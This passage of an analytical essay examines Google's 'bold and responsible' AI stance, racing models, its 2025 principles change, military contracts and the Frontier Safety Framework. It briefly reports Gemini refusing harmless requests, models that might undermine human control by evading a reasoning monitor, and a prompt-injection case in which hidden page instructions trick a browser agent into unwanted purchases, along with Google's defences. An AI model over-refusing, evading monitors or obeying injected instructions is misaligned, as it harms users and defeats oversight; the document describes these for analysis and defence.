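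The example leaves out two things that favour launching. If the company waits, users lose six months of a useful product. If the rival's chatbot is just as dangerous, people who use it instead will suffer much the same failures, so the public might benefit far less from the delay than the example suggests. Hinton used a version of this second argument about his own career, telling *The New York Times* that if he hadn't done the work, somebody else would have. He called it "the normal excuse", in remarks carried by Fortune. The argument is sometimes a good one, but every company in a race can make it, and if they all act on it, none of them will do the testing.

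### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when every competitor reasons this way. In it, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

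A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and his co-authors call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind losing to a rival, and at *e* = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

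*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that fraction is 1 or more.

With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses one fifth, and the chance is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, so that *e* = 0.5, both choose complete safety. Every team in the model wants to avoid disaster, since it would lose everything it could have won, but competition alone is enough to make the teams take the risk.

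A version of Hinton's remark about leaders also holds in the model. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 80%, and a lead of 0.1 only 10%. By this formula, a company in Google's position could be very cautious in 2021, but much less so after ChatGPT. The model exaggerates the pressure on Bard, though, because it assumes one race with one winner, while a company that launches its chatbot six months late can still win back customers.

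People seem to behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned the player more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and more often when they were behind than when they were ahead. The researchers had not planned those comparisons, which makes them weaker evidence than a planned test. In the planned test, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference. If executives behave like these players, making a company bear more of the harm might change its behaviour less than the arithmetic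 suggests.

### Pichai's race to be responsible

Pichai wrote in the *Financial Times* on 23 May that some people had tried to reduce the moment to a competition, but that "what matters even more is the race to build AI responsibly" (quoted from the text reposted as Today in the Markets' *Google CEO*). He gave Universal Translator as his example and did not mention Bard. Manyika had already told Marketplace that Google was going at its own pace, which is hard to reconcile with the company's internal push to speed up after ChatGPT.

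Companies compete on whatever customers pay for, so a race to be responsible, though welcome, is unlikely. People can see within minutes that one chatbot writes better than another, but they can't easily tell whether a company spent six more months testing its chatbot.

Pichai's more useful suggestion was regulation. He wrote that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well", and asked the United States and Europe to work together on rules. In the example above, a rule requiring both companies to test for six more months would prevent most of the careful company's loss of 30, because its rival could not launch first.

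Gan has quantified this idea with a model of three companies developing much more dangerous systems. The inputs are hypothetical, so the results show how the forces compare and are not forecasts. When the companies race, the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If each still competes but bears all the harm that its own research adds, the chance falls to 33%. If each bears only its share of that harm but no longer gains customers by being early, it falls to 12%. A common rule on how fast all three may go lowers it to 6%. A company that slows down alone lowers the chance much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

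Companies might also restrain themselves without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each speed up or pause in response to the other. The firms race when the risk of a disaster that would end both their profits is low, but when that risk is high enough, mutual restraint is a stable outcome and racing no longer is. Harmful chatbot advice, such as a recommendation to use tapeworms, did not threaten to put Google and Microsoft out of business, so this kind of restraint was never likely in 2023.

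Kneese complained to De Vynck that big technology companies were asking for regulation while "quickly shipping products with little to no oversight". A company can consistently do both, though her complaint sounds like a charge of hypocrisy. A company that would gladly wait if its rivals had to wait too still has a strong commercial reason to launch until someone makes its rivals wait.

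## The phrase in Google's principles and conduct, 2024 to 2026

In early 2024, Google renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini and let it create images of people. It turned that feature off within about three weeks. When users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War and for popes, Gemini had drawn Black and Asian Nazi soldiers and female popes, according to CBS News' *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says its AI app problems are "completely unacceptable"*.

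Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players may not want them all to look alike. Google had not allowed for requests where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

The engineers were trying to be responsible, but they didn't test the feature well enough. Testing a handful of historical subjects would probably have revealed the problem. Pichai promised staff structural changes and better launch processes, The Decoder (2024) reported, and Google expected to restore the feature within weeks. It instead waited until August, when it gave paying customers early access after more testing, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. Six months is a long time for a company trying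 to keep pace with Microsoft, and the wait counts in Google's favour. But everyone could see the failure and trace it to Google, and companies have the strongest commercial reasons to fix failures of that kind.

### The AI Principles of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 AI Principles. The new ones have three headings: "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". The first two take up the phrase "bold and responsible", which Pichai had first used to rally his staff.

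Google's *AI Principles* states that the company's approach to AI "must be both bold and responsible". It defines being bold as innovating rapidly, putting AI into products that people everywhere use, and helping to solve scientific and social problems. Being responsible means meeting users' needs and "broader responsibilities" while protecting "user safety, security, and privacy". This definition of responsibility suits a chatbot, where the user is usually the person at risk, but poorly suits a weapon or a surveillance camera, where the people at risk are not the users. Only the vague phrase "broader responsibilities" could cover them.

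Google also dropped the list of applications that it would not pursue.

| Subject | 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | No rule |
| Surveillance | No surveillance technology that violates international norms | No specific rule, but a promise to promote privacy |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes them | Oversight and due diligence to "align with" them, and with user goals |
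| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Almost the same wording, now under "Bold innovation" |
| Answering to people | Feedback, explanations and appeal | Human oversight and feedback |

Google kept the test of benefits against risks but dropped the bans, so its reviewers now have to use the test for cases the bans used to settle. Suppose an army wants software that chooses targets for drones. Under the 2018 rules, reviewers had to reject the software if its main purpose was to injure people. Under the new rules, they have to weigh the benefits, such as fewer soldiers killed, against the risks, such as civilians killed by mistake. Colleagues who want the contract can dispute both estimates, and Google makes the final judgement itself.

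Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) noted that the old list also gave employees rules to cite when they objected to a project, though it conceded that nobody outside Google knew how closely the company had followed them. Employees can point to a ban much more easily than they can prove that an executive has overestimated a project's benefits.

The change was smaller than some of the criticism implied. The old exclusion for "overall harm" already weighed benefits against risks, so dropping it changed little. In the post that accompanied the new Principles, Google's leaders also promised that its work would "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, which is firmer than the wording in the Principles themselves. The promise still doesn't replace the weapons ban, since international law permits armies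 to use many weapons.

### Google's reasons and the objections

In that post, Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and Manyika argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. They noted that the G7 countries and the International Organization for Standardization had published common frameworks for developing it safely. They also described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead and companies should help to support national security.

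The point about general-purpose technology is true but does little to justify the change. Google can't foresee everything customers will do with a chatbot, but the old ban didn't require it to. The ban covered technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and a chatbot isn't one. Common standards also do little to justify the change. They can help a company find and manage the risks of a targeting system, but the company still has to decide whether to build one.

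Competition between states is a much better argument. If authoritarian governments are putting AI into their armed forces and the best companies in democracies refuse to help their own governments do the same, democracies may end up weaker. Even a person who dislikes weapons can find this persuasive, but it supports a narrower change than the one Google made. Google could have kept the ban and made an exception for democratic governments, but the new Principles do not mention democracies.

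Hassabis and Manyika did not mention the pledges that Google was dropping. When the news agency AFP asked about them, a spokesperson referred it to their post, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). AFP noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and that Trump had quickly rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety. The timing hints at a political motive, but Google also had an older commercial one. *Google revises AI principles lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* observed that the pledge had set Google apart from Amazon and Microsoft. Google was therefore giving up work that they were free to take.

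Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch wrote to Pichai on 19 February, complaining that Google's "vague language" gave no guidance on which technologies it would or would not develop (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). They asked seven questions and wanted answers by 7 March. The questions included whether Google had already deployed anything that could be considered a weapon, and whether it would consult workers and affected communities before starting projects that conflicted with the 2018 rules. The question about consultation was the most practical, because Google could have agreed to consult them without restoring any of the bans.

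Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called on Google to reverse the change and on states to pass binding rules. It warned that Google could now sell products that power mass surveillance or target-generation software. Human Rights Watch predicted "a race to the bottom" and argued that a company's ability to abandon its own red lines so suddenly shows why voluntary rules cannot replace law. That argument is hard to answer, because even people who agree with Google's change on weapons have learned that it can drop its other promises in the same way.

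The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) was milder. It found Google's wish to stay competitive understandable but called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless", and asked Google to justify the change and detail its safeguards.

### Military work since the change

Google has since become a large supplier of AI to the American military. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions, Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to Gemini. The platform had 1.5 million daily users by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5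 million*. At the end of August the Pentagon announced that it was adding ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

Much of this might have been acceptable in 2018. A chatbot that helps an officer write a memo is not a weapon, and Google said then that it would keep working with the military on things like training and recruitment.

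In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified missions for any lawful purpose except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo carried in Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026). These exceptions are much narrower than Google's 2018 bans, which protected people everywhere from surveillance and covered any technology built mainly to injure people. The terms of the agreement were not public, so outsiders could not check how firmly it binds the military.

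On 1 May the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Pentagon, named Google among eight companies with agreements to supply AI for classified networks. Some of Google's staff objected, as they had in 2018 over Maven, when protesters got Google to give up the contract and adopt a ban. A director left in June, complaining that management had "lost its moral compass", according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two Google DeepMind researchers had also left by October, and cites a BBC report that others had left or were preparing to. Google kept the work this time, and the protesters had no ban to appeal to.

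### The Frontier Safety Framework

On the day it rewrote the Principles, Google published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for severe risks from its most capable models. For these risks, the framework provides a rule for what happens when a safety review conflicts with a launch date. Google's executives had offered no such rule in January 2023.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) defines "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. One is the ability to make a major cyberattack ten times cheaper, and another is the ability to fully automate AI research at a competitive cost. Google says it regularly tests its strongest models and sets an alert threshold below each level, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches the level between tests.

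When a model reaches a level of capability that criminals or hostile states could misuse, Google's developers add safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the risk far enough. Google makes the model generally available only if an internal governance body finds that argument adequate. If the available safeguards are too weak, Google may pause the release or even further development.

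Google also prepared for models that might deliberately undermine human control. It planned to have an automated monitor check a model's written reasoning for signs of this. It had no solution for models able to evade such a monitor and listed the problem as future work.

The framework is more precise than anything in the AI Principles, but Google did not fully commit to it. It wrote that its adoption of these protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explained that security is a collective-action problem. If an equally capable model can be stolen from a careless competitor, Google's expensive security measures protect the public much less. This is true, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

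Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, no longer contains the sentence with "may depend". But Google may still consider what other public models can do when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little danger if a rival's model is just as capable and has few safeguards. This reasoning lets the least careful company set the standard, as did the employees' claim that Bard was safer than its rivals.

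*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, considers this version a meaningful improvement, partly because Google now begins to manage some risks before they become severe and has strengthened its defences against theft by insiders. But the review finds that Google had not explained who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Those were the issues in the dispute over Bard, when two Google reviewers wanted to stop the launch and their director removed the recommendation.

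### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Seven weeks after publishing version 2.0, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. It opened the model to some users on 25 March 2025 and to free users of the Gemini app within days. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the first release, and experts told TechCrunch that it lacked important safety details.

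Google had promised such documents several times. In voluntary commitments made at the White House in 2023, it agreed to publish reports on all significant new models that it released to the public. In May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish protocols for severe risks and to be open about how they applied them (METR, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Weeks before the release, the company wrote in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) that it published model cards for its most capable models, partly to help policy leaders assess their safety.

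None of these promises clearly set a deadline, which gave Google a defence. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in early April that Google had already tested the model for safety. She said the release was experimental and that Google would publish a card when the model became generally available.

Google had also called Bard experimental. That label is reasonable when a few hundred testers are trying a product, but it means very little once anyone can use the product for free. The defence has another weakness. If Google had finished its safety tests before 25 March, it only had to write up the results, which a company that can train such a model can surely do on time. If it had not finished them, it released the model too early.

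On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by not publishing its safety information when it released the model. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, they argued that the release set a dangerous precedent. Google told *Time* that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. This reply addressed testing but didn't really answer the complaint about publication.

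The letter may overstate the breach, since the Seoul text sets no timetable for individual models. The 22-day delay also probably hurt few people. But publishing a document on time is one of the easiest things a responsible company can do, and Google had invented the model card, in a 2019 research paper. If it misses an easy commitment when it is in a hurry, people have reason to wonder whether it will keep harder ones.

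Google's practice has improved since then. When it launched Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model against the critical capability levels. Under version 2.0 of the framework, the governance body had to approve a safety case only before general availability, which arguably left out experimental releases. Under version 3.1, Google assesses a new frontier model's critical capabilities before first releasing it outside the company, except in low-risk cases such as release to a small group of trusted testers.

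### Testing and the meaning of "responsible" in 2026

Google's *Progress Report*, published in February 2026, describes the company's goal as being "bold" and "responsible" in both developing and using AI. It reports that a team of specialists who try to make Google's products misbehave completed more than 350 exercises in 2025. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments of the model from outside firms, including Apollo Research. A forum at Google DeepMind reviews and approves each model's release.

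This is far more than Google told the public about Bard in 2023. The count of 350 exercises shows effort, but Google does not report how many launches the exercises delayed or stopped. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have any real power over the schedule.

The best example in the report is a new feature of Google's Chrome browser that lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites. A malicious page can contain hidden instructions that trick such an agent into doing things like buying something the user never wanted. Google therefore has a separate model check each proposed action and veto any that don't fit the user's request. It also limits which sites the agent can draw on, and requires the user to confirm purchases and social media posts. This illustrates well the productive tension that Manyika described in 2023.

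Google has also widened the meaning of "responsible". Richardson and King (2026) announced the year's report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report*, writing that responsibility is not only about stopping bad outputs but "also about enabling broad access to these tools". On its public policy site, Google acknowledges that people associate AI responsibility with avoiding risks, and adds that it sees a second aspect, improving lives and solving problems.

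This has some merit, since a company that could warn people about floods and didn't would be acting irresponsibly. But Manyika had already defined boldness as doing useful things for everybody. If responsibility includes that as well, the two words overlap, and an executive who wants to launch a product early can claim to be both bold and responsible. The tension that Manyika admitted in 2023 remains, but it is harder to see because it is now between two parts of responsibility.

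Pichai used the wider meaning the day after Google announced the report, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*, Pichai (2026) urged world leaders to pursue AI boldly, approach it responsibly and work together on it. His examples of boldness included AlphaFold and monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers. Under "Be responsible" he talked about data centres, undersea cables, training for workers, and a watermarking tool that helps people check whether a picture is real. Most of these also expanded Google's business. He did not mention testing models before release or the severe risks in Google's own framework, and he left it to governments to address "key risks". The audience partly explains this, because many of the leaders there worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

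### Pace and regulation

Google's leaders were more open about danger when interviewers asked them directly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said that a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would take coordination. Manyika told Bloomberg in the autumn that any existential risk has to be taken seriously, according to Kanchwala's *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate* (2026). He added, "Capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities."

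This goes further than anything Manyika said at Google I/O in 2023. If capability must not outrun risk management, then a company has to slow down whenever it does, even if that delays a benefit such as better flood forecasts. Google's framework has a version of this rule, which lets the company withhold a model until safeguards are ready. But Manyika did not say who would decide that capability had got ahead, or whether Google would stop if its rivals carried on. He called the contest "a race to get it right", much as Pichai had in 2023. Hassabis's remark about coordination suggests that Google would rather slow down with its competitors than alone. Regulation could bring that about, and Manyika repeated Pichai's 2023 line that AI is too important not to regulate. He described oversight as a job for industry, government and society together, which leaves open how much outside oversight Google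 would accept.
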